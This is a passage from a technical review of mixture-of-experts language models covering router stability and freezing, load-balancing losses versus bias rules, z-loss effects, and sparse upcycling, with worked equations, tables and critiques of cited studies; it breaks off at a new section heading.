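These effects are far larger than the 1 to 2% that Dai and colleagues found. Mini-Qwen3's perplexity falls from 15.5 to 5.8, but the same model gained only 2.8 points on average across six benchmarks.

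One possible reason for so large a gap is that the router leaks information about the next token, which the model has to predict. When Roller and colleagues routed each token by the identity of the next one, perplexity dropped to 1.97. Grouter's network is an encoder, and Xu and colleagues credit its success partly to its view of the whole text. If later tokens are not hidden from it, its choice of experts could leak information about the next one. Its training target came from a router that sees only earlier tokens, so a perfect copy would leak nothing, but a rough copy might. Xu and colleagues also report a comparison that is partly reassuring. After 10 billion tokens, Mini-DS-V2-Lite had a loss of 3.318 with the encoder, 3.342 with a decoder, which normally cannot see later tokens, and 3.359 with a simple network that has no attention. But Grouter's advantage widened as training went on,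 so the decoder version would have to run to 30 billion tokens to rule out a leak.

Even without a leak, the evidence that stability itself helps is weak. Xu and colleagues blame unstable routing for sudden jumps in gradient size, but they saw the same jumps with hash routing, which never changes. Their best baseline, a learned router with a balancing loss and a penalty on large scores, beat both StableMoE and the hash table. They also built a Grouter from a 550-million-parameter model they had trained on 30 billion tokens. Its routing was just as fixed, but it only roughly matched the learned router. So the benefit seems to depend much more on how good the copied routing is than on whether it stays fixed.

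### The complaint that routing settles too early

*Ban&Pick* makes the opposite argument. Early in training, the router learns which kinds of text to send to which experts, while a balancing loss limits how often it can use any one of them. Routing then settles, but the experts keep learning, and a few become much better than the rest. The router still uses these few at the frequencies it fixed earlier, which are too low.

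The evidence comes from finished models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat has 64 routed experts per layer and activates six for each token. Researchers forced it to run one of the three most used experts in a layer for every token, in addition to the router's six. Adding expert 43 in layer 1 raised accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by 1.81 points. Adding three such experts together raised it from 71.67% to 74.39%. The researchers searched through all the candidates on Winogrande itself, so part of the gain is probably luck.

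A second test is more convincing because they chose the experts differently. They removed heavily used experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed on a set of maths questions. Most removals had almost no effect, but a few had a large one. When they forced the most influential expert, number 18 in layer 9, to run, the model correctly answered 5 of the 24 problems it had got wrong on another maths benchmark. Boosting three such experts raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 80.67% to 85.33%, or seven more correct answers out of 150.

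Replacing the router's weakest pick with the chosen expert at every token was unstable and lowered accuracy on two of three maths benchmarks. The swap worked much better when they allowed it only for tokens where the router already ranked that expert in its top 16. So the router's ranking was broadly sound, and the useful swaps involved experts ranked close to the cutoff for selection. Yoon and colleagues also found room for improvement among near alternatives.

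There is therefore reasonably good evidence that some experts in these models deserve more use, but it is an inference that early settling caused the shortfall. *Ban&Pick* acknowledges that its researchers could not repeat pretraining with different routing or balancing rules. It bases the timing of settling on the OLMoE saturation figures, one of which it mistakenly credits to OpenMoE. Those figures leave about a fifth of selections still to change at 40% of training. The premise that experts keep changing after their routing settles is plausible, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* tests a version of it at the level of single neurons.

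Other causes could produce the same shortfall. The router gets no useful gradient from experts that did not run, so it could miss a good expert no matter how late it settled. All the models in the *Ban&Pick* tests had also been post-trained, which may have improved some experts without a matching change in how often the router picks them.

### How far the two sides conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the runs are put on the same scale.

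| | Dai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | *Ban&Pick* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2022 | 2026 | September 2025 |
| Experts per mixture layer | 32 or 64 | 32 to 256 | 64 to 160 |
| Active experts per token | 1 | 4 to 8 | 6 or 8 |
| Size of the models | Up to 3.6 billion parameters | 350 million to 7 billion | 16 to 236 billion |
| Phase | First 31 billion tokens | First 30 to 50 billion tokens | After pretraining and post-training |
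| Evidence | Tokens that change expert, and loss | Tokens that keep all their experts, and loss | Accuracy when extra experts run |

The whole StableMoE run was as long as 0.6% of OLMoE's pretraining. Dai and colleagues saw tokens changing experts "near the end" of their run, at around 25 billion training tokens, which is roughly when OLMoE reached its first public checkpoint. Routing can still be fluctuating at that point and settle early in a run of trillions of tokens. The runs also differ in their number of experts, and Jha and colleagues found that routing was slightly less stable with more experts.

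The conflict is over the remedy, since freezing early would lock in the immature choices that *Ban&Pick* criticizes. Dai and colleagues' test favours freezing early, but it used only one active expert and a lookup table that ignores context, so it is weak evidence about a router that could learn to use context later. Xu and colleagues' results point the other way. Copying routing from a weak model gave no gain, while copying it from a strong one gave a large gain, as one would expect if a young model's choices are poor. The possible leak makes this evidence less secure than the size of the gain suggests.

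Stable routing is also a doubtful goal by itself. In the models of Jha and colleagues, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made routing more stable but experts less specialized, as measured by how much damage removing one did. This does not fit the assumption of Xu and colleagues that stable routing lets experts specialize.

A developer can also steady the router without freezing it. In *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts*, Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2026) argue that frozen routing cannot adapt as the model's representations change. For image models, they added a loss that pushes the router's choices towards those of a second router, which takes a trained dense model's features as input. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, rose from 77.85% to 78.78% in their smallest model and from 82.63% to 83.34%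 in the next size up. The loss also reduced routing fluctuation, and assignments settled earlier.

### An experiment that could decide when to freeze

Such an experiment would branch copies off one pretraining run at several points, for example at 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of training. Each copy would continue on the same data with its routing frozen, while the original kept learning its routing to the end. To test the *Ban&Pick* argument, routing would be loosened late in training in another set of copies, perhaps by adding noise to the scores, to see whether tokens are assigned to experts better once the experts have matured. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds would show whether differences as small as those between Dai and colleagues' freezing points are real.

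Routing that depends on context is hard to freeze. If only the router's weights are frozen, assignments can still drift as the hidden states change. Keeping a frozen copy of all the layers below would prevent this but require much more computation. A small separate router, as in StableMoE and Grouter, takes little computation but copies the original imperfectly. The experiment would therefore also have to measure how much the loss rises at the swap, so that the effect of a poor copy isn't mistaken for the effect of freezing at a bad time.

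Without the late-loosening copies, five freezing points and the unfrozen original would take about 5.1 full runs per seed. At the length of the largest FLAME-MoE run, that is about 117 billion tokens, well within reach of an academic cluster that can train one such model. No one appears to have published this experiment for a language model with several active experts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares two runs that differ only in whether the router is frozen, but it does so in reinforcement learning, long after pretraining has fixed most of the routing. The closest test is still Dai and colleagues' comparison of three freezing points with a run that never froze its routing.

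## How load balancing affects which experts specialize

Without load balancing, routing still settles, but on very few experts. Any division of labour worth preserving therefore depends on a balancing rule. Developers mostly use either an extra loss that penalizes uneven loads or a small bias on each expert's score. Below, "specialization" refers to which tokens an expert receives, unless functional specialization is specified.

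### A loss on uneven loads

For a batch $B$ with $|B|$ tokens, let $f_i$ be the fraction of tokens that use expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average of its softmax weight $p_i(x)$ over all tokens $x$ in the batch, whether or not the expert runs. With $n$ experts, the auxiliary loss is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n\,\big(f_1 P_1 + f_2 P_2 + \dots + f_n P_n\big)$$

Developers multiply the load-balancing loss by a small coefficient, 0.01 in OLMoE, and add it to the prediction loss. The fraction of tokens sent to each expert, $f_i$, jumps when a token changes experts, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore treats $f_i$ as a constant and can lower the load-balancing loss only through the router's softmax weights.

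Take a layer with four experts and one active expert per token.

| Expert | Fraction of tokens $f$ | Average weight $P$ | $f \times P$ | Push on one token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 | down by 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | up by 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 | up by 0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | up by 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.325, so the loss is 4 × 0.325 = 1.3. Perfectly even routing would give 1, and sending everything to one expert with full weight would give 4. The last column is for a token whose own softmax weights equal the averages, and its values are not yet scaled by the coefficient and the batch size. Expert 4 received no tokens, but the loss still raises its score.

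### A bias instead of a loss

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, removed the extra loss and gave each expert a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. The router picks the experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the ordinary score. After each batch, the rule compares the expert's token count $c_i$ with the average count $\bar c$:

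$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

The step $u$ is usually 0.001. The bias affects only the choice of experts, not the weight on their outputs. It uses counts from past batches because counts from the current text could leak information about later tokens.

With 100 tokens and the loads in the table, the counts are 50, 25, 25 and 0. Expert 1's bias falls by 0.001, expert 4's rises by 0.001, and the other two don't change. Suppose a token scores 0.62 with expert 1 and 0.55 with expert 4, both higher than its other scores. If the loads stay this uneven, the gap shrinks by 0.002 per batch, and the token moves to expert 4 after 36 batches. A token with a gap of 0.30 would take about 150 batches to move, so the rule moves tokens with small gaps first. The bias sends no gradient to the router, but expert 4 now trains on tokens it would otherwise never have received.

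Wang and colleagues tested both rules on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the loss, the busiest expert's load exceeded the average by 72% in the smaller model and 52% in the larger one. With the bias, the excess was 4% in both. Perplexity was also slightly better with the bias.

Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found the reverse when they used the FLAME-MoE recipe.

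| Comparison | Measure | Auxiliary loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1B | Perplexity, lower is better | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3B | Perplexity | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1B with a softmax router | Perplexity | 9.604 | 9.599 |
| Ahrac and colleagues, 1B | Perplexity on training text | 15.09 | 15.01 |
| Teng and colleagues, 746M | Average accuracy, higher is better | 54.0% | 50.8% |
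| Teng and colleagues, 10.3B | Average accuracy | 66.3% | 64.3% |

Wang and colleagues mainly used a sigmoid router, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. They found the bias harder to adjust with a softmax router, which OLMoE also has, so they made the bias's steps proportional to the load error. They also lowered the loss coefficient to 0.0003, which gave the best perplexity for that router, and the advantage of the bias nearly vanished. Teng and colleagues used steps of 0.01 in their larger model, and steps of that size made the biases fluctuate late in training in Wang and colleagues' tests. But Teng and colleagues' smaller model did about equally badly with steps of 0.001, so the step size doesn't explain the conflict.

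A well-tuned auxiliary loss therefore reduces prediction quality only slightly, at least at these sizes. OLMoE uses the largest coefficient that Wang and colleagues tried, and its formula gives a loss eight times as large as theirs for the same routing, because it does not divide by the eight experts per token. OLMoE's balancing pressure may be well above the best setting.

### OLMoE without the loss

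Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with the balancing loss and another without it. The model trained with it had lower training and validation loss after only a few billion tokens. Without it, the router at first sent all first-layer tokens to the sixth expert. Some tokens later moved to the first expert, but most of the remaining experts stayed unused. The imbalance spiked early and then fell slowly over the next few billion tokens.

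This unbalanced layer would look extremely settled by the saturation measure, because each token would keep going to the same expert. But the experts would not divide the work between them. Stable routing is useful only if the tokens are spread over many experts.

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the load-balancing loss but worried that, by forcing the model to use all experts about equally, it could keep them from specializing in particular kinds of text. They suggested that this may be why earlier work found little specialization. They also thought that some experts should perhaps run more often than others, as shared experts do, but the loss penalizes a model for learning such a pattern.

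The load-balancing loss constrains only the total number of tokens per expert, so its effect depends on how common a kind of text is. In OLMoE, each expert should receive 12.5% of all tokens, and arXiv papers make up only 0.5% of the training data. An expert that takes every arXiv token still reaches an average load if it also takes about 12% of the other text, which is why OLMoE can have a first-layer expert that receives nearly all arXiv tokens despite the loss.

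Code is about 2.5% of the data. An expert that took all the code and nothing else would get a fifth of the average load, and the load-balancing loss would push other text towards it. An expert can therefore handle all of a rare domain, but the loss discourages it from handling only that domain. Web pages are 95% of the data, so no expert can take them all without becoming heavily overloaded.

The finished OLMoE model spreads tokens fairly evenly across its experts on the text that dominates training, but much less evenly on narrower sources. Perfectly even routing would give a balancing loss of 8, because each token uses eight experts. The loss was 9.09 on general web text, 13.85 on code from GitHub and 14.48 on Wikipedia.

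### Do the router's rows become alike?

A router row $r_j$ normally learns mostly from the tokens that its own expert processes, which is how the router and the expert come to respond to similar inputs. The auxiliary loss adds a signal from every other token, because $P_j$ averages the softmax weights over the whole batch. The gradient on row $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial r_j} = \sum_{x \in B} \beta_j(x)\, x, \qquad \beta_j(x) = \frac{n}{|B|}\, p_j(x)\Big(f_j - \sum_i p_i(x) f_i\Big)$$

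The sum in the brackets is the average load of the experts, weighted by the token's routing weights. Training moves expert $j$'s row away from $x$ if the expert's load is above this average, and towards $x$ otherwise. This happens even when the expert does not run. Ahrac and colleagues argue that every row therefore picks up information from the whole token stream, so the rows become more alike and lose what is specific to their experts.

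To test this, they compared two of their 1-billion-parameter models, which started from the same weights. One used the bias rule and the other the auxiliary loss. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of router rows in three layers.

| Layer | Average similarity with the loss | Average similarity with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

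The rows were nearly three times as similar with the load-balancing loss. But that run also had a router z-loss, a penalty on large router scores, so the models differed in two ways. Judging by the gradients, the z-loss seems to matter more for this result.

Adding $\beta_j(x)$ over all experts gives exactly zero. In the earlier table, the four pushes are −0.28, +0.09, +0.06 and +0.13. With plain gradient descent, the balancing loss therefore cannot move all the rows in a common direction. The z-loss can. It is

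$$L_z = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\Big(\ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}\Big)^2$$

and its gradient on each score is

$$\frac{\partial L_z}{\partial z_j(x)} = \frac{2}{|B|}\, p_j(x)\, \ln \sum_i e^{z_i(x)}$$

which has the same sign for every expert. If all 64 scores are 0, the logarithm is 4.16, and the penalty pushes all of them down until each reaches −4.16. The router has no constant term that could lower every score at once. The rows have to do it together, by pointing partly away from the average hidden state, and this shared part makes them more similar. Under AdamW the pushes need not cancel exactly, so the balancing loss may also contribute. Some other cause must exist too, since the rows had a similarity of 0.13 to 0.32 without either penalty. A run with the balancing loss but no z-loss would separate the two effects.

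Similar rows also don't necessarily mean worse routing. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), with a similarity of 0.92. For any token, this changes both scores by the same amount, so the same expert scores highest and gets the same softmax weight. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, although Ahrac and colleagues argue that a large shared part leaves it less signal to tell experts apart. Subtracting the average row before computing the similarities would show whether those differences had shrunk.

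The other results suggest that the effect on quality is small. Perplexity was 0.5% higher with the loss than with the bias on the training text, 0.7% higher on held-out web text and 0.5% higher on a third collection. OLMoE, which trained with both penalties, was the only one of three models in which selected experts responded more strongly than unselected ones in every layer by both measures. If the auxiliary loss destroyed the link between routers and experts, that link should have been weakest in OLMoE.

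### Large penalties on router scores

In OLMoE's test, a z-loss with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced spikes during training and improved the loss and the benchmark scores, but it lowered speed by about 2%. Muennighoff and colleagues did not try other coefficients.

Li, Jin and colleagues report in a blog post that a z-loss with a large coefficient made the experts in the last layer collapse, though it helped the first layers. Their models had about 50 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and 512 experts per layer. They conclude that developers misuse the z-loss as a balancing tool, although its original purpose was to keep numbers within a safe range.

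Li and colleagues also argue that counting tokens can miss a collapse. Suppose every token uses two experts and each expert gets the same number of tokens, but one expert always has 95% of the weight when it runs. The token counts are perfectly balanced, yet that expert supplies most of the output for every token it handles. They therefore measure imbalance in both the number of tokens and the total weight each expert receives.

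They describe two ways for experts to fail. In late layers, a few experts tend to dominate. In early layers, the router barely distinguishes between experts, so they share the tokens evenly and learn much the same thing. The second pattern fits the slow settling of routing in OLMoE's first layer, since small changes in nearly equal scores can easily move tokens between experts.

The post's main illustration of this split is a checkpoint from a run without any z-loss, so it supports the difference between early and late layers but not the claim about collapse. The post dates that checkpoint to 16 billion tokens, though its step count, batch size and text length multiply to about 168 billion. Collapse does not follow from the formula alone either, because the penalty lowers the highest scores most when the scores' exponentials sum to more than 1. The warning is relevant to anyone who raises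 the coefficient, but one blog post on one model design is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Three phases of balance in OLMoE

Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, tracked load balance across 20 OLMoE training checkpoints and described a rise, a plateau and a decline.

He treats routing as a game in which tokens choose experts and pay a price for crowding. Let $q_i$ be the average router score of expert $i$, which he calls its quality, and $\mu_i$ its share of the load. If every token weighs quality against crowding, the loads should satisfy

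$$\mu_i \propto e^{\,q_i - \gamma \mu_i}$$

The congestion coefficient $\gamma$ sets how strongly an expert's load counts against it. At each checkpoint, Mouzouni measures the scores and loads on a small text sample and finds the nonnegative $\gamma$ that fits them best. The fitted $\gamma$ is large when the loads are much more even than expected from the average scores.

Suppose two experts have average scores that differ by 1. Without a crowding penalty, the softmax would divide the load 73 to 27. If the actual division is 60 to 40, the penalty coefficient is $\gamma = (1 - \ln 1.5)/0.2 \approx 3$. A division of 52 to 48 gives $\gamma \approx 23$, and 51 to 49 gives $\gamma \approx 48$. Near perfect balance, moving one token in a hundred from one expert to the other can halve or double the coefficient.

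| OLMoE step | Tokens | Coefficient $\gamma$ | Spread of average scores | Normalized load entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21 billion | 13.7 | 4.10 | 0.923 |
| 20,000 | 84 billion | 31.4 | 3.34 | 0.962 |
| 40,000 | 168 billion | 38.8 | 2.74 | 0.971 |
| 100,000 | 419 billion | 27.2 | 2.41 | 0.970 |
| 400,000 | 1.7 trillion | 26.6 | 2.25 | 0.980 |
| 750,000 | 3.1 trillion | 15.9 | 2.19 | 0.979 |
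| End | 5.1 trillion | 8.5 | 2.24 | 0.974 |

Mouzouni interprets the router as first learning to spread tokens evenly across experts, then keeping the load balanced while the experts specialize, and finally allowing some imbalance to send tokens to better experts. In the last 100 billion tokens of OLMoE's second version, the coefficient stayed between 9.4 and 10.8, which suggests that the late learning-rate decay changes little.

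**The samples are small.** The values for most checkpoints come from 50 texts with 673 tokens in total, about 13 each. With eight experts per token, each expert in a layer is selected about 84 times on average, so its count can vary by roughly 11% through chance. The highest value, at step 40,000, comes from only 20 texts. The intervals for the start, the peak region and the end don't overlap, so the rise and fall on this text are probably real, but their size is less certain. The paper's layer-by-layer values for the finished model, apparently from a separate sample of 119 texts, average about 18 over the 16 layers instead of 8.5.

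**The game predicts loads hardly better than a softmax does.** Mouzouni proves that, when loads are nearly even, his equilibrium reduces to an ordinary softmax with an adjustable temperature, a number that makes the weights flatter or sharper. For the finished model on held-out text, the error in predicted load was 0.199 for the game, 0.200 for the softmax, and 0.301 for assuming equal loads. He acknowledges this and says the game's value lies in following the coefficient over time. He also acknowledges that the qualities come from the same router whose loads they are meant to explain. Other ways of averaging the scores gave a similar curve, but those scores also came from the router.

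**Specialization can raise the coefficient without any balancing.** Suppose there are ten tokens and two experts. Six tokens have scores of 3 and 0, and the other four have scores of 0 and 2. The average scores are 1.8 and 0.8, which again differ by 1, and the load splits 60 to 40 because each token goes to the expert with its higher score. The fitted coefficient is again about 3, although nothing penalizes crowding. A rise in the coefficient could therefore mean that different tokens have come to have higher scores for different experts. Mouzouni's own test suggests that such differences matter. Sorting tokens into four groups cut the average error by 30%, and a separate softmax for each group then did slightly better than the game that links the groups.

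Mouzouni interprets a fall in the score spread, the gap between the highest and lowest average expert scores, in two opposite ways. When the spread falls in the first phase, he describes the experts as converging. When it falls from 2.41 to 2.25 in the second, he takes this as a sign that they are specializing. The spread alone can't distinguish these cases, because average scores would be similar whether the experts were interchangeable or each excelled on an equal share of the tokens. The spread also did not fall steadily, contrary to the paper's claim. It reached 2.17 at step 200,000 and then rose slightly.

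Layers 12 to 15 never developed a positive coefficient. Since OLMoE's later layers settled first, the account explains least about the layers where routing formed fastest.

### OpenMoE's late surge

Mouzouni repeated the measurement on six OpenMoE checkpoints, with 30 texts each, and considers the result a replication.

| Training tokens | 200B | 400B | 600B | 800B | 1T | 1.1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
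| Coefficient $\gamma$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 35.6 | 27.3 |
| Load entropy | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

OpenMoE's coefficient peaks about 90% of the way through training, compared with 3% in OLMoE, after a long stretch at zero that OLMoE lacks. Mouzouni suggests that the router had not yet learned to balance during that stretch, perhaps because OpenMoE has only four mixture layers. But OpenMoE's load entropy was already between 0.925 and 0.952 then, as high as OLMoE's when OLMoE's coefficient was 11 to 14.

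The coefficient surged after OpenMoE changed its data and objective at 780 billion tokens. It was zero at the last checkpoint before the switch, rose to 3.3 within 20 billion tokens after it, and reached 35.6 after another 200 billion. The surge could therefore be a response to the switch rather than a stage that every router passes through. There is no OpenMoE run without the switch to test this.

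However, the expert shares of the two word pieces that Xue and colleagues plotted barely changed across the switch. The coefficient may have jumped because average scores shifted or because other tokens moved to different experts. Measuring top-k overlap between the 600-billion and 800-billion checkpoints would distinguish these explanations.

### Trying to have both

Balance and specialization are compatible in principle. If half the tokens go to one expert and half to another, the loads are equal and the division is as sharp as possible. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea for post-training, where the text is narrower and equal loads are harder to justify.

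Guo and colleagues describe a loop in which the balancing loss sends tokens to poorly matched experts, the experts grow more alike, and the router then distinguishes between them less. To break the loop, they keep the balancing loss and add two others. One penalizes experts whose outputs for the same token point in similar directions. The other rewards variation in an expert's softmax weight from token to token, so that the expert gets high weight on some tokens and little on others. They report up to 45% less overlap between experts, balance as good as before, and benchmark gains of up to 23.79% over models with the balancing loss alone. The tests cover fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the extra losses would change how routing forms in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier dropped the balancing loss during fine-tuning and got slightly better scores.

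Teng and colleagues intervene during pretraining. They object that equal traffic doesn't make every expert competent, so a token that goes to a lower-ranked expert may suffer. Their method keeps the standard balancing loss and works in four steps:

1. For each token and each expert that ran, multiply the token's prediction loss by the expert's softmax weight and by the length of its output vector.
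2. Average these products over the batch to get a loss for each expert, and smooth it over time.
3. Give experts with a higher loss a larger training weight.
4. Train on the weighted sum of the expert losses.

Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 66.3% to 67.7% in the 10.3-billion-parameter model. The added loss from forcing tokens to use middle-ranked experts was 4.3% lower than in the standard model. Experts also reportedly became more specialized by domain and more competent in their own domains, which covers specialization in both the routing and the functional sense.

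The mechanism may differ from the one they propose. With the reported step size of 0.01, two experts whose losses differ by 1 get training weights that differ by only about 1%. In the smaller model, step sizes from 0.1 down to 0.0001 gave accuracies of 54.9%, 54.4%, 55.2% and 54.9%, compared with 54.0% for standard training. At the smallest step size, the experts' weights are practically equal, yet accuracy was still 0.9 points higher. The gain may come from the first step, which gives more weight to tokens that draw a strong response from their experts, rather than from the extra weight on weak experts. Each setting was also run only once, and accuracy varied between settings by nearly as much as the gain.

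### Before routing settles, or afterwards?

Load balancing clearly acts before routing settles. Without the balancing loss, OLMoE's first layer concentrated on one expert within the first few billion tokens. In the earliest public checkpoint, which was trained with the loss for 21 billion tokens, up to 60% of selections were already in place. The assignments that later persist therefore formed under the balancing loss.

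The loads kept evening out after that checkpoint. The normalized entropy of 0.923 at step 5,000 corresponds to about 46 equally used experts out of 64, and the value at step 35,000 corresponds to about 57. Many expert selections were still changing during this period. The balancing loss probably caused some of those changes, but the published figures do not separate them from changes caused by the prediction loss.

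Balancing pressure should affect fewer tokens later in training. The coefficient $\beta_j(x)$ shrinks as the loads become equal, and the bias rule can move only tokens whose scores are close. OLMoE's loads also stayed about as even during fine-tuning without the load-balancing loss, which fits the idea that early balancing leaves a routing pattern that stays balanced without it. However, the bias rule might keep a few tokens switching between two experts indefinitely. After each batch, it adjusts the bias of every expert whose load is not exactly average, which can repeatedly change where a token with nearly tied scores is sent.

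A direct test would continue one pretraining run from several checkpoints with the balancing loss switched off, for example at steps 5,000, 50,000 and 400,000. If loads collapsed only in the earliest branch, balancing would matter mainly while assignments form. Comparing the two 1-billion-parameter models of Ahrac and colleagues, which started from the same weights, would take less compute. Expert 5 in one need not correspond to expert 5 in the other, but one can count how often two tokens that share an expert in the first model also share one in the second. If the groupings largely agreed, the choice of balancing rule would affect how many tokens each expert receives more than which kinds of tokens are grouped together.

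## How identical copies of a dense network become different experts

OLMoE's experts started from different random weights, so their outputs differed from the first step. In sparse upcycling, every expert starts as a copy of a trained dense model's feed-forward network, so at first the router chooses among networks that all compute the same thing. The experts can specialize in the functional sense only if further training makes the copies differ.

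### The upcycling recipe

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, described the method for language and image models:

1. Copy the dense model's attention, normalization, embedding and output weights unchanged.
2. In some of the layers, half of them by default, replace the feed-forward network with several copies of itself, usually 32.
3. Give each of these layers a router with random weights, the only part that the dense model lacks.
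4. Continue training with the dense model's batch size, weight decay and learning-rate schedule.

Upcycling was meant to reuse the compute already spent on a dense model. The language experiments used T5, which reads a text with one stack of layers and writes its answer with another. Two upcycled T5 models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense counterparts on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after extra training that used about half as much compute as the original run. An image model needed 13% extra training with upcycling, and 58% without it, to gain one point on a version of ImageNet with ten examples per class. With very little extra training, the upcycled and dense models performed about the same.

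A mixture model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's original compute to catch up with the upcycled T5 model, which received the same amount of additional compute. Komatsuzaki and colleagues think the model trained from scratch improved faster because its learning rate was higher and its experts could develop separately from the start.

Upcycling also lowered quality at first, and the drop was larger with very many experts. A small calculation with two copies shows one likely cause of this drop and when training would push the router to favor one copy over the other.

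### Two copies with weights that sum to one

Suppose two experts run for a token, and the layer rescales their weights so that $q_1 + q_2 = 1$. If both experts are copies of the same dense network $E$, the output is

$$y = q_1 E(x) + q_2 E(x) = E(x)$$

The layer computes exactly what the dense model computed, whichever copies run. Let $g$ again be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The gradient on the first expert's score is then

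$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1} = q_1 q_2 \; g \cdot \big(E_1(x) - E_2(x)\big)$$

and the second expert's score gets the same value with the opposite sign. For identical copies, both are zero. At the first step, only the balancing rule and any penalty on large scores can therefore move the router. If just one expert runs per token, its weight is always 1, and the prediction loss never gives the router a gradient, even after the copies have diverged.

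The copies themselves do get gradients. In a dense network near the end of training, the gradients from different tokens still point in different directions, but they roughly cancel. Dividing the tokens among copies can leave each copy with gradients that no longer cancel.

Suppose a dense network with a single neuron, $E(x) = w \cdot x$, has to give the right answer for three tokens. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$, where $y$ is the output and $t$ is the right answer. The best weights are $w = (0.33,\ 0.33)$, which get all three tokens wrong. Two copies of this network become the experts, and the router starts with the random rows $r_1 = (0.2,\ 0)$ and $r_2 = (0,\ 0.1)$. The router sends each token to one copy and gives that copy's output a weight of 1.

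| Token $x$ | Right answer | Dense output | Gradient on the weights | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | (−0.67, 0) | Copy 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.33 | (0, −0.67) | Copy 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.67 | (0.67, 0.67) | Copy 1 |

The three gradients add up to zero, so the dense network has stopped learning. But the gradients for copy 1 total (0, 0.67) and those for copy 2 total (0, −0.67), so the copies move in opposite directions. With enough training, copy 1 reaches (1, −1) and copy 2 reaches (0.33, 1), and all three answers are right.

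The router's random weights determined which copy learned what. Swapping the two rows would have swapped the copies' roles. If the rows had sent all three tokens to copy 1, the gradients would still have cancelled and neither copy would have changed.

Copy 2's first weight never moves from its dense value of 0.33, because the only token copy 2 receives has a zero in that position. In a real expert, weights that matter little for the tokens it receives could likewise stay close to their dense values.

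The copies can also diverge when they process the same tokens, if the router gives them different weights, because the copy with the larger weight gets the larger gradient. If the router always weights them equally, they get identical gradients and stay identical throughout training, apart from numerical noise.

Upcycling may therefore reverse the order in which routing and experts develop. In models trained from scratch, the random initial assignments disappeared within 200 steps. An upcycled model already has meaningful hidden states, so even a random router sends similar tokens to the same copies. Training on the prediction loss does little to change these assignments, so routing could be stable from the first step, before the experts differ.

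Two things could change this. A random router may send most tokens to a few experts, in which case the balancing rule will quickly move many of those tokens to other experts. AdamW also rescales each update, so it can turn a tiny difference between copies into a normal-sized router update, unless the balancing gradients are much larger than the gradients from that difference.

### When the weights sum to less than one

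OLMoE's softmax over all the experts leaves the selected ones with a total weight $P$ below 1. With identical copies, the output is

$$y = P\,E(x), \qquad P = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{Top-}k(z)} p_i$$

A new router that scores all experts about equally gives $P \approx 2/8 = 0.25$ with eight experts and two active, and $P \approx 2/32 = 0.06$ with 32. The layer then adds only a small part of what the dense network added to the hidden state. Komatsuzaki and colleagues' router also divides a total weight of 1 among all experts, which would help explain why adding experts made the initial drop larger.

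The router now gets a gradient, but it concerns the size of the output and not the choice of copy. For an expert $i$ that ran and an expert $j$ that did not, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(1 - P)\; g \cdot E(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = -\,p_j\,P\; g \cdot E(x)$$

Both copies of the single neuron compute the same $E(x)$. If their scores are 0.2 and 0, the chosen copy has a weight of 0.55, which reduces the output for the token (1, 0) from 0.33 to 0.18, while the right answer is 1. The gradient on the chosen copy's score is −0.067, so training raises that score and reinforces the router's arbitrary first choice. Training would have raised the other copy's score if the router had picked that one.

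For the token (1, 1), the right answer is 0 and the output is too large. The gradient is 0.060, so training lowers the chosen copy's score until the token moves to the other copy. That copy gives the same output, so its score falls too, and the token can switch back and forth until the copies differ. Dense training fitted the size of $E(x)$ to a weight of 1, so shrinking it probably hurts most tokens, and self-reinforcement should be more common than switching.

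Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried rescaling each token's weights to sum to 1, because in the dense model a single network with full weight had processed every token. This improved upcycled image models but made the language models worse. The calculation above predicts the improvement, since the rescaled layer starts closer to the dense model, but not the decline in the language models. They suggest the difference comes from the routing rules, because the image models used expert-choice routing everywhere, while the part of T5 that writes text used top-2 routing.

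### OLMoE's upcycled run

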